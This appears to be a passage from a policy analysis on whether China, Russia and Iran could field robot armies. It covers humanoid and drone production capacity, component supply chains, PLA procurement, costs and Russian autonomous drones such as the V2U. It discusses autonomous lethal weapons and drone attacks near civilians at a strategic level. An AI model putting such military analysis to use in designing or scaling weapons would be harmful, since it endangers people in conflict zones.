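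Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, because their tolerances are measured in micrometres rather than nanometres and factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies accept lower profits than the established Japanese suppliers and are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

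### Factories for ten million humanoids

Denain and Rivière based their estimate of factory space on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assumed it would produce 60% of that, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, which is close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or ten square kilometres. Denain and Rivière compare this to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take 40,000 workers, at 2,000 per plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run the factories.

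RoboFab is an unreliable basis for these numbers, because it now makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year and the calculation assumes that its output will rise at least twelvefold. The staffing estimate may also be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, the 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers, although large plants usually need fewer people per robot. China could probably find that many, since it has almost 300 million migrant workers.

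China's clearest advantage is in construction. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière expect a new robot factory in China to take six to nine months if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

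One Chinese project has already moved faster than that. Lingyi iTech, a components supplier, went from planning to production at a robot plant in Beijing in four months, with help from the city government. The plant opened in May 2026 with targets of 10,000 robots a year initially and 500,000 by 2030. If all 500,000 were humanoids, the plant would need as many planetary reducers as the whole world makes today.

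### What the world could make by 2030

Taking parts and factories together, Denain and Rivière arrive at these rates of world production for the end of 2030:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | Near the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids a year | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds a year | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones a year | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

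The figures depend on a demand shock at the end of 2027. Humanoid makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years at full speed, so the range is lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison. Drone makers can respond sooner because they don't need purpose-built plants. Denain and Rivière also assume that people manage and staff the whole expansion, and leave out robots that build other robots.

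The shock they have in mind is a leap in what robots can do. Government orders on a wartime scale might have a similar effect, as they did for tanks and aircraft, even if the robots were less capable.

Forecasts of ordinary growth are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and BofA expects 1.2 million. If China kept 90% of the market, it would make roughly 460,000 to 1.1 million a year. That would be enough for a robot army even without a shock, if the robots could do the work.

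### Foreign parts and Chinese magnets

These limits are all for the world's supply of parts, and China would have fewer parts if its foreign suppliers stopped selling to it. Its biggest weakness is computing. Chinese robot makers, including Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, use Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that go inside the robot, and many train their robots in Nvidia's simulation software. MERICS notes that American export controls have not focused on such chips but could target them as they become more powerful.

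SMIC could probably make replacements, at least for a modest number of robots. If each robot needed a chip the size of a phone processor, a million robots a year would take about 260 of SMIC's wafers a month at the yields discussed earlier. If the chip were as large as one of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 950, they would take about 1,900. China's advanced capacity was under 20,000 wafers a month by the low estimate, so ten million robots a year with the larger chip would use almost all of it, leaving very little for data centres.

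China also imports precision parts. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for exact positioning, according to MERICS. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, identified servo motors, reducers and sensors as areas where the country depended too much on foreign technology. Chinese suppliers have since caught up in many of these. A Chinese ranking of key components still rates Japan A, China and Europe B, and the United States C.

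Other countries depend on China for more basic parts. A robot's motors need strong permanent magnets, which contain rare earths, and China dominates their supply. China's electric-car industry also gives robot makers cheap batteries, sensors and cameras. MERICS reports that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components, though this is a share of companies, not of output.

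In July 2026 the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, citing risks of disruption and cyberattack. The ban protects American robot makers from Chinese competition at home, but it doesn't give them another source of magnets. American makers also have much higher costs than their Chinese competitors. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one version of Tesla's Optimus cost $50,000 to $60,000 at low volumes, well above the price of some complete Chinese robots.

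If trade broke down, China would lose access to the best chips and some precision parts, while its rivals would lose materials they need to make robots in large numbers. China could probably keep making robots, but they would be less capable.

### What the humanoids do now

Few humanoids work in factories. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing took 12.8% of shipments and warehouses 4.9%, while entertainment took 33.6% and research and training-data collection 27%, according to Counterpoint figures in Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026). Manufacturing and warehouses together received about 3,900 humanoids in those six months, fewer than the number of industrial robots China installs every week.

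Smart Analytics Global's figures are more favourable, with over 70% of shipments going to industrial and commercial customers. The figures may differ because "commercial" could include robots that greet visitors or perform for paying audiences. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from such jobs. Counterpoint expects AgiBot, for example, to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still testing robots, according to IT之家.

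In April 2026, Reuters reporters visited a training centre in the southern city of Liuzhou, where people with headsets and handheld controllers guide more than 100 humanoids through simple tasks. The robots' AI learns from recordings of the movements. An experienced trainer got one usable movement in 50 attempts, while a novice got one in 300. A staff member said the robots could do simple tasks at only 20% of a person's speed or output, but might catch up in two or three years.

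Galbot's robots have had better results picking medicines from pharmacy shelves in more than two dozen Chinese cities. They take about a minute per item, and the company says they succeed more than 95% of the time. But pharmacy shelves are predictable, and robots often fail at a task they have learnt when the lighting, the angle or the object changes. That would be a serious problem on a battlefield.

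Speed also affects whether a humanoid is worth buying. The Chinese brokerage Guotai calculates that a humanoid priced at 160,000 yuan would pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. MERICS puts the average price at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A robot working three shifts a day at 20% of human speed would do 60% of one worker's job, so it would be worth only 96,000 yuan, before repairs and electricity. At half of human speed, which UBTech's founder has described as the level of humanoids in factories, it would be worth 240,000 yuan. Prices and abilities would therefore not have to improve enormously before companies bought humanoids for ordinary work.

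The lack of training data may be harder to overcome. The industry has about 500,000 hours of good data and needs 100 million, according to estimates that the analyst Poe Zhao cited to Reuters. In principle, 100,000 humanoids recording for eight hours a day could collect that much in about four months. But if only one hour in 50 were usable, it would take 17 years, and every robot would need a human trainer. Better AI models may learn from less data, or from simulations and videos of people. American companies lead in some of the most advanced robot AI, according to The Business Times' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). The article quotes the co-founder of the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, who calls the brain "the weakest link".

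### A market that the state supports

Much of the demand for humanoids comes from the Chinese government. National, provincial and local authorities spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier and $6 million in the first half of 2024. For comparison, AgiBot's revenue in the same six months was close to $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTech won contracts worth at least $123 million from state-owned companies in the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year.

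The government also helps finance production. Robotics is central to the national plan for 2026 to 2030, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Authorities allocated more than $20 billion to humanoids in the year to May 2025, according to Gulf Today (2025). Beijing city has a $14 billion fund for AI and robotics, according to The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025), and some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. The largest fund, a national one of 1 trillion yuan, is spread over 20 years and also covers other new technologies.

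Private investors are also funding the industry. Chinese companies working on AI for robots raised $14.1 billion in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier.

This money has produced more manufacturers than the market needs. In November 2025, China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble, with more than 150 companies making very similar robots, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025). Renting a dancing robot cost about $1,500 a day in 2025 and now costs $440 to $600. Many founders and investors expect companies to start failing or merging in late 2026 or 2027.

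A shakeout would hurt investors more than it would reduce China's ability to make robots. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that the same approach had depressed prices for years in other industries but left China with a few companies that could compete anywhere. Most suppliers and factories would outlast the weaker brands. The government could use the spare capacity for its own orders, much as countries fighting in the Second World War converted car plants to make military vehicles.

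## Turning Chinese robots into a fighting force

The Chinese military has publicly ordered very few humanoids so far. Baptista (2026) reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, academic studies and company documents for Reuters and found that military research on humanoids had sped up in 2025 and 2026. The review found no evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had put an armed humanoid into an operational unit.

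### Tenders, prototypes and a plan for six robots

In May 2025 the PLA invited bids to supply one humanoid, with installation and training. A notice four months later, with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main research university, was for a system to help humanoids perceive their surroundings and handle objects. In June 2026 the PLA set aside roughly $300,000, enough to buy six or seven full-size humanoids at 2025 prices, for equipment to collect and label training data for humanoids. The data would come from cameras, radar and motion sensors and cover the kinds of ground the robots could cross. Baptista could not determine whether anyone had filled the two 2025 orders.

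These records would not show secret purchases, but those can't be very large yet, because the world will probably make only about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, mostly for civilian uses. The public orders are mostly for perception, handling and training data, which are also the weak points of civilian humanoids.

The most detailed plan is an August 2025 study from the defence university's test centre in Xi'an. It models an assault on an enemy-held building by soldiers and six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles. The robots split into two teams and help clear the building room by room. The researchers assumed equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years, and did not specify the robots' weapons or how they would deal with civilians. The study indicates what Chinese planners want, but does not show that any robot can do this work.

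Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, has come closest to a product. Its Fuxi humanoid weighs about 90 kg and can identify people and raise an alarm on sentry duty, according to company material in People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026). An operator can also control it remotely, and the robot copies their movements in real time.

On 3 December 2026 Chinese state television showed an armour-clad humanoid crawling and placing a dummy demolition charge. The Straits Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* reports that prototypes exist for engineering, reconnaissance and chemical defence. A Norinco spokesman said the robot could navigate and patrol by itself. But in Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*, the military commentator Song Zhongping judged from the footage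 that it still needed a person to steer it around obstacles. Both claims may be true, since following a known patrol route is much easier than crossing rubble.

Armed quadrupeds are further along. At the same air show, Chinese firms displayed a "robotic wolf" with a 100-round shotgun for hitting drones within 100 metres, and a larger "robotic tiger" that can carry a rocket launcher and a grenade launcher. People still operate such machines mainly by remote control, according to Global Times' *‘Robotic wolf’ with anti-drone shotgun, ‘robotic tiger’ make debut at Airshow China*.

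### Links between civilian makers and the military

Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. In November 2025 the industry ministry set up a 65-member committee to write national standards for humanoids. The founders of Unitree and AgiBot are vice-chairs, according to *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025). Other members come from universities that do defence research and from CETC, a state company that supplies the PLA with electronic warfare and command systems.

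Standards could make it much easier to mobilise civilian robots. If all Chinese humanoids used the same batteries, connectors and encryption, the army could requisition different brands and still repair them and link them together. Cheung expects the committee to make humanoids "dual-use by design", with secure communications and resistance to electromagnetic interference. But Cheung infers this from who sits on the committee, and some of those features would also help in disaster relief.

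State arms makers are also developing humanoids. Norinco leads a new robotics consortium of centrally owned state companies. The aircraft maker AVIC showed an 80 kg humanoid, Fengxing-001, at the Beijing robot conference where Unitree and UBTech also exhibited. AVIC staff said that two or three of the robots could load missiles onto an aircraft, a job that takes four to six people (Global Times, *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications*, 2026).

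### What a combat robot needs that a factory robot doesn't

**Endurance** is limited by battery weight. No public figures show how much power a military humanoid uses, so this estimate is based on an assumed average of 0.5 kilowatts (kW) and a battery that stores 0.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram. Running for 24 hours would take 12 kWh, or 48 kg of battery, more than half of Fuxi's total weight. Fengxing-001 can walk with a load of 20 kg. Carrying 20 kg of spare batteries would add ten hours but leave no capacity for a weapon or armour. Teams could swap batteries every few hours, but people or machines would have to bring fresh ones to the front.

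**Ruggedness** means surviving mud, rain, heat, falls and nearby explosions. Engineers know how to achieve it with seals, stronger joints and armour, though these add cost and weight.

**Maintenance** would be an enormous job. AgiBot told Global Times that mass production and long-term maintenance are entirely different challenges from building a prototype. If a million robots ran day and night and each broke down once every 200 hours, mechanics would face 120,000 breakdowns a day.

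**Communications** have to be secure and hard to jam. Encryption is cheap, but it doesn't prevent jamming. A thousand robots in a town, each sending video at 5 megabits a second, would need 5 gigabits a second of radio capacity, and their transmissions could give away their positions. The humanoid on Chinese television can also use optical fibre, which an enemy can't jam, but a cable can snag on doors, stairs and rubble.

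**Perception** is harder to buy. Changes in lighting and objects already cause civilian robots to fail, and a battlefield adds smoke, debris and people trying to deceive the machine. The robot must also tell soldiers from civilians and recognise when someone is wounded or surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not reliably interpret signs of surrender, because these depend on context and intent.

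**Autonomy** matters most when a remotely controlled humanoid loses contact with its operator. The robot can then stop, try to walk back or carry on. Stopping is the easiest to program, but it would mean a jammer could immobilise a whole unit at once.

Money and factories can therefore supply rugged bodies, better radios, spare parts and mechanics, and can ease the battery problem with frequent swaps. Improving perception and autonomy requires better AI. More spending on training data may help, but nobody knows how much would be enough.

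#### Who decides to fire

China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control. It did not specify whether a person must approve every shot or could just choose an area and let the robots fight inside it. In July 2025, an article in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, discussed letting a humanoid fire on a living target after a person had verified the target. The newspaper also warned that humanoid fighters could cause "indiscriminate killings" and called for legal and ethical research, according to Dang in *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*.

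If a person had to approve every shot, a robot could not fire while its link was down. With one operator per robot and three shifts a day, a million humanoids would also need three million operators, more than the PLA's roughly two million active personnel. Such a force would not count as a robot army in the sense used here. If one person could supervise 20 robots, 150,000 operators would be enough, but the robots would have to do most things by themselves.

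The policy could change in a war, but the PLA's habits may also favour human control. Cheung (2025) argued in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the PLA's centralised command structure could slow the move to fully autonomous fighting.

### Whether humanoids are the right machine

Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Baptista that humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, where hands and legs help with climbing and handling objects. For simpler reconnaissance and supply work, Chou thinks machines with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to field in large numbers.

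| Task | Machine that usually suits it better | What a humanoid could add |
|---|---|---|
| Watching an area | Drone, or quadruped indoors | Little |
| Attacking in the open | Drone | Little |
| Carrying supplies or wounded soldiers | Wheeled or tracked vehicle | Help on ladders and steep stairs |
| Carrying a heavy weapon | Quadruped or vehicle | Little |
| Guarding a base | Fixed cameras and quadrupeds | Checking papers, opening doors and lockers |
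| Clearing a building | Quadruped or small drone first | Moving obstacles, opening doors, climbing |
| Using equipment built for people | Humanoid | Placing charges, loading missiles, driving old vehicles |

Speed is one reason for these choices. AVIC gives Fengxing-001's jogging speed as 3 km/h, so it would need ten minutes to cross 500 metres of open ground. TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) describes a Norinco vehicle that can carry out support missions autonomously at 50 km/h, a speed at which it would cross the same ground in 36 seconds. Some humanoids can run much faster than Fengxing-001, and a few beat Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, though a race is a poor test of how well a robot would cross a battlefield.

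Quadrupeds are also cheaper than full-size humanoids. Unitree sold 17,946 quadrupeds in the first nine months of 2025, which brought in 42% of its revenue, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The company's reported growth since then implies revenue of about 1.17 billion yuan in those months, so the average quadruped sold for roughly 27,000 yuan, or $4,000. A full-size humanoid costs as much as 11 of them.

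Humanoids may be most valuable where they save the military from replacing old equipment. AVIC is testing one to fly aircraft, so far only in simulation. Its staff said that a version without legs could turn an old aircraft into a drone for a tenth of the cost of rewiring it. An air force with hundreds of retired jets might find that useful, but it would need only hundreds of robots.

### A budget for one million humanoids

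Unitree's average price probably understates what a million full-size humanoids would cost, because most of the humanoids it sold in 2025 were the medium-sized G1. It earned 868 million yuan from more than 5,500 humanoids that year, with a gross margin of 60% across its main businesses, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). That is about $23,000 per robot, and if the margin on humanoids was the same, each cost only about $9,000 to make. Unitree's full-size H1 sold for nearly 600,000 yuan ($88,000) in 2023.

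The budget below uses $45,000 as today's price, about what Leju's full-size Kuavo cost in 2025, and $20,000 as the price after mass production. Forecasts of production costs support the lower figure. The American bank BofA expects a humanoid's parts to cost $13,000 to $17,000 by 2030–2035, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. The consultancy Bain expects production to cost $10,000 to $20,000 per robot by 2035, according to Yicai Global's *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*.

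80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes, as a rule of thumb, that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, which gives a similar answer. Manufacturers will have made about 70,000 humanoids across 2025 and 2026. Making a million more would take the total through almost four doublings, so the last one would cost about 0.8^3.9 = 42% of the starting price, or $19,000. The average over the whole million would be nearer $25,000, because the early ones would cost more.

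There is less evidence for the table's other assumptions, which are that making a robot fit for combat doubles its price, that repairs cost 10% of the purchase price a year, and that an enemy destroys 5% of the force each month.

| First year of a war | Assumption | Today's price | Mass-production price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million civilian humanoids | $45,000 or $20,000 each | $45 billion | $20 billion |
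| Making them fit for combat | Doubles the price | $45 billion | $20 billion |
| Replacing losses | 5% a month | $54 billion | $24 billion |
| Repairs | 10% of purchase price | $9 billion | $4 billion |
| Electricity | 0.5 kW each, day and night, at 8 cents per kWh | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| **Total** | | **$153 billion** | **$68 billion** |

China's official defence budget for 2026 is $277 billion, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). The first year would cost 55% of that budget at today's price and 25% at the lower price, excluding weapons, transport and operators. In peacetime, China could spread the purchase over five years for 3% to 7% of the present budget a year, so it can afford the robots if they work.

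Of all these assumptions, the loss rate matters most. At the mass-production price, losses of 1% a month would cut the total to $49 billion, while losses of 20% would raise it to $140 billion. Using today's price instead makes almost as large a difference in the first year, but prices should fall as output grows, whereas losses have to be replaced every month for as long as the war lasts.

Factories would also struggle to replace heavy losses. If China lost 5% of its robots a month, it would need 600,000 new humanoids a year, more than the 500,000 that could be built with the world's present output of gearboxes. World output of humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 would replace losses of only about 0.5% a month. Better AI would reduce losses by helping the robots see, hide and react, so factories would have to make fewer. Cheap drones would increase losses. If an attack drone cost $500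 and one in ten hit its target, destroying a $40,000 robot would cost $5,000.

Building the first million humanoids would also take time. Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 50,000 in 2026, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). A million would take China 20 years at that rate, or two years at the gearbox limit. Denain and Rivière consider world output of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. At that rate, the world would produce a million in four to eight months.

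#### Power and chips

A million machines drawing 0.5 kW each would use 0.5 GW, about half of what Colossus 2's computing hardware needs. Over a year they would use 4.4 TWh, or 0.04% of the electricity China generated in 2024. Supplying that power away from the grid is harder. If diesel generators produced 3.5 kWh per litre, the force would burn about 3.4 million litres a day, enough to fill 170 large tankers. An army could manage that, though the tankers and generators would be obvious targets.

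Onboard chips would not be a serious limit either, even if Washington stopped sales of the Nvidia modules that many Chinese humanoids use. Making a million large replacement chips a year would take less than a tenth of the low estimate of China's advanced chipmaking capacity. Reuters found patents and tenders showing that PLA affiliates already wanted and used Huawei chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). The shortage of HBM would not delay the robots, because they can use ordinary memory.

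### How soon it could happen

The view that a Chinese robot army is close rests mainly on the pace of civilian robot production and the PLA's interest in the technology. In December 2025, the PLA command responsible for Taiwan released an AI-generated video of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming the island's defences. Two days after the 2026 robot games, PLA Daily urged researchers to speed up the move from laboratories to military training grounds. The Daily Wire's headline, *China readies vast army of humanoid military robots* (2026), goes well beyond the Reuters review that the article relies on, which found research and small purchases.

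Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks humanoids are not yet practical battlefield systems but "could very well be" in five to ten years, the same period the Xi'an researchers assumed. Wang Yonghua, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, gave no date but said this would require technical breakthroughs, lower costs and industrial-scale production. China is well on the way to the last two. The United States is at a similarly early stage with military humanoids. The US Army has launched a competition with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

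Collin Koh, a security researcher in Singapore, is more cautious about the new prototypes. Quoted in *China prezintă costume robotizate de luptă, inspirate din science-fiction* (2026), he regards the air show as largely a signal to China's rivals and thinks outsiders still don't know how well the PLA can make its different systems work together. That uncertainty applies to quadrupeds and drones as well as humanoids.

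It seems reasonable to guess that small numbers of humanoids will be working beside soldiers in five to ten years, and civilian use should give some warning. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint expects noticeably more growth in the use of humanoids in logistics, electronics and car factories in the first half of 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If humanoids still need constant help in warehouses after that, they will not be ready to fight without it. A force of hundreds of thousands that does most of what soldiers do would need much better AI, and there is no good basis for predicting when that will arrive. China would probably put such AI first into drones, vehicles and quadrupeds, which are cheaper than humanoids and which its factories can already make in larger numbers.

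## Russia and Iran: mass-produced drones without frontier AI

Neither Russia nor Iran has an AI company near the frontier or a robot industry like China's, but both make attack drones in large numbers. The best known is the Shahed, a propeller-driven flying bomb that Iran designed and Russia now mass-produces under the name Geran. The original version carries a warhead of about 50 kg for hundreds of miles. Four years of fighting in Ukraine have shown that a state can do a lot with such drones and very little AI.

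### From Iranian design to Russian mass production

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, first used the Shahed drone in 2019 against Saudi Arabia, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Russia received its first shipment in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine. That autumn it agreed to pay $1.75 billion for the right to build the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan originally meant for Western investors. The Alabuga plant began by assembling Iranian parts. A second plant, in Izhevsk, started making its own version in 2023.

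The site of the Alabuga drone factory had two buildings under construction in late 2021, and the complex had up to 116 buildings by early 2026, according to satellite images in CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*. The whole zone grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, and builders have cleared a 450-hectare site to the south, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares*.

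Estimates of drone output come mostly from Ukrainian intelligence and leaked documents. The Kyiv Independent gives early figures for Alabuga. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) reports the newest estimate from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts launches rather than output.

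| Period | Drones a month | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 230 | Gerans built at Alabuga |
| January–September 2024 | 640 | Gerans built at Alabuga |
| Early 2026 | over 5,500 | Reported output at Alabuga, probably including decoys |
| August 2026 | about 3,000 | Jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s built |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | All long-range drones launched at Ukraine, including decoys |

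The last two rows agree well. About 44% of the drones launched in November, or 2,800, had jet engines, which is close to the 3,000 a month that HUR estimated. Both figures probably rely on Ukrainian data, but they come from different methods, counting launches and estimating factory output. Russia wants to raise production. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom about a carbon-fibre plant that could add 28,000 drone bodies a year by 2029. The increase would be 78%, which implies a current output of about 36,000 a year.

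A Geran-2, the propeller version, costs $35,000 to $80,000 to build, according to DroneXL (2026). UNITED24 Media cites a lower estimate of $20,000 to $50,000, but also Ukrainian analysts who think $50,000 to $70,000 is more realistic. At DroneXL's estimate, building 36,000 a year would cost $1.3 billion to $2.9 billion, or 4% to 8% of the cost of Colossus 2. Jet-powered versions probably cost more.

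Alabuga uses many low-skilled workers, including local teenagers and recruits from Africa. CSIS found housing there for about 20,000 people and cites reports of up to 12,000 North Korean workers, though it is unclear what they do. If 20,000 people make 66,000 drones a year, each makes about three, whereas Denain and Rivière's staffing estimate for humanoid factories assumes more than 80 robots per worker. The comparison is rough, since Alabuga also makes many of its own parts and housing capacity is a poor measure of staff, but it suggests that building robots in wartime could take far more people than they estimate.

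### Foreign parts under sanctions

China supplies many of the Geran's parts, including engines, antennas, modems and cameras. Russia has replaced some of them. By October 2026, Alabuga was making its own equivalent of the Chinese jet engine in the Geran-4, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*. The Slovenian tabloid Slovenske novice's *Alarm za Kijev in Zahod* reported that Russia makes 90% to 95% of the parts itself. Even if that is right, the other 5% to 10% could include every advanced chip.

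Russia still depends on the West for chips. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, searched Ukraine's catalogue of parts from captured and crashed Russian drones and identified 705 that could support AI. US-headquartered companies made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese companies made under 9% of all 705 parts. These shares are by manufacturer, not seller, and most of the chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong. The processors range from simple controllers to Nvidia modules, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI the drones can run.

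Some of the parts are too new to have come from pre-war stocks. The Kyiv Independent reported that a Geran-5 Ukraine recovered in January 2026 contained an American timing chip made in September 2025. Export controls keep Russia from getting data-centre chips in large numbers, but they have not stopped the trade in small parts with many civilian uses.

### How much the drones do by themselves

Russia's Geran drones can navigate and resist jamming without AI. The first Gerans flew to coordinates that their crews had entered before launch, using satellite navigation with motion sensors as a backup. When Ukraine jammed the satellite signals, Russia fitted antennas with several elements, which can cancel interference from several directions at once. A four-element antenna can resist three jammers, and by the end of 2025 some Gerans had antennas with 16 elements.

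The newest Geran-4 can also navigate by camera. Its computer compares the ground below with stored images of the route and corrects the course. This method cannot be jammed because it needs no outside signal.

Since the summer of 2025, Gerans have also carried radios that pass signals from one drone to the next, so an operator in Russia can watch live video from a drone deep inside Ukraine and steer it to a new target. Russia's most important drone has therefore become more capable partly through more human control.

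Jamming is often worst near the target, so several Russian drones can fly the last stretch of an attack without an operator. The cheapest example is the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that originally cost about $300. An operator picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the radio link fails. The software tracks contrast and movement in the image and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

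**Choosing targets.** Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon. It carries a computer from Nvidia's Jetson family, which Chinese humanoid robots also use, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free image-recognition program from 2020. Examples that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other radio link, so nobody could have steered them after launch. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

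The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. They fly in groups of six or seven, and Bondar infers that they may recognise each other by markings on their wings. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. However, V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved in the attack.

The Russian military considers its computer vision fairly mature but its language AI experimental, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) expects drones to still need operators in the medium term, because one that flies 200 km alone may make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

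Much less is known about Russia's plans for ground robots. In June 2025, President Putin ordered that the next ten-year armament programme include them, but the programme is secret.

### How far this is from a robot army

At November's rate, Russia would launch about 77,000 long-range drones a year, including decoys. That is not far short of the hundreds of thousands in the definition of a robot army, and the smaller drones that soldiers fly at the front would take the total well past it. But long-range drones normally fly only once, so Russia is using them up like ammunition and has no standing force of that size. Even if it stockpiled them, they would do only a few of a soldier's jobs.

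The drones also need a lot of people. A draft Russian strategy sets a target of 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and forecasts that the country will need nearly a million drone specialists by then, mostly operators, technicians and other applied staff. A true robot army would need far fewer people per machine. The V2U comes closest to this, but it is unclear how many Russia has made, and it can only search for targets to strike or film.

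Russia could probably make its drones more autonomous without frontier AI, since the V2U's software is small and free. But better image recognition alone won't enable a machine to search a house, deal with a wounded prisoner or repair another machine.

### Russia's computing power

Russia's national AI strategy aims for 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) of computing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073, which is well below the frontier. Reaching that target would take about 500 H100s if it refers to 8-bit operations, or about 15,000 if it refers to the 64-bit operations used in scientific supercomputing. Even 15,000 is just over 1% of what Colossus 2 had in mid-2026.

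The target may not cover everything Russian companies own. Bondar cites 2024 reports that Indian firms, including drug makers, had shipped Russia servers containing $300 million of Nvidia chips. At the H100's release price, $300 million would buy about 9,000 H100s. China's stock of smuggled chips is more than 70 times as large.

Still, 9,000 H100s would be enough for a serious project. If they were all in one place, they could finish the main training run of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in seven or eight weeks, based on the earlier estimate. The trial runs and later stages of training would take most of a year. So a shortage of chips may not prevent Russia from building a good model a year or two behind the frontier. But with so few chips, Russia could not keep up with laboratories that have over a million H100e each, and it would have little capacity to run the model once it was finished.

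Russia can't easily make up for its shortage of AI chips by renting computing power, because the American rule of November 2026 also covers Russian companies. Huawei has worked with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on cloud computing, but there is little sign that Chinese AI chips are reaching Russia in large numbers.

#### Sber and Yandex

The two leading Russian developers are Sber, the group built around Sberbank, and Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine. Both released language models in 2023, GigaChat and YandexGPT respectively, after Western services had left, according to Gateway House. It is hard to say exactly how far these models are behind the frontier, but customers' choices give some indication. On Yandex's own cloud platform, Yandex models handled only 54% of the text in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*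 (2026). Alibaba's Qwen had 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5%. Price explains some of this, as the Chinese models are cheap and easy to pay for, but a company with a clearly better model would not normally lose nearly half the traffic on its own platform.

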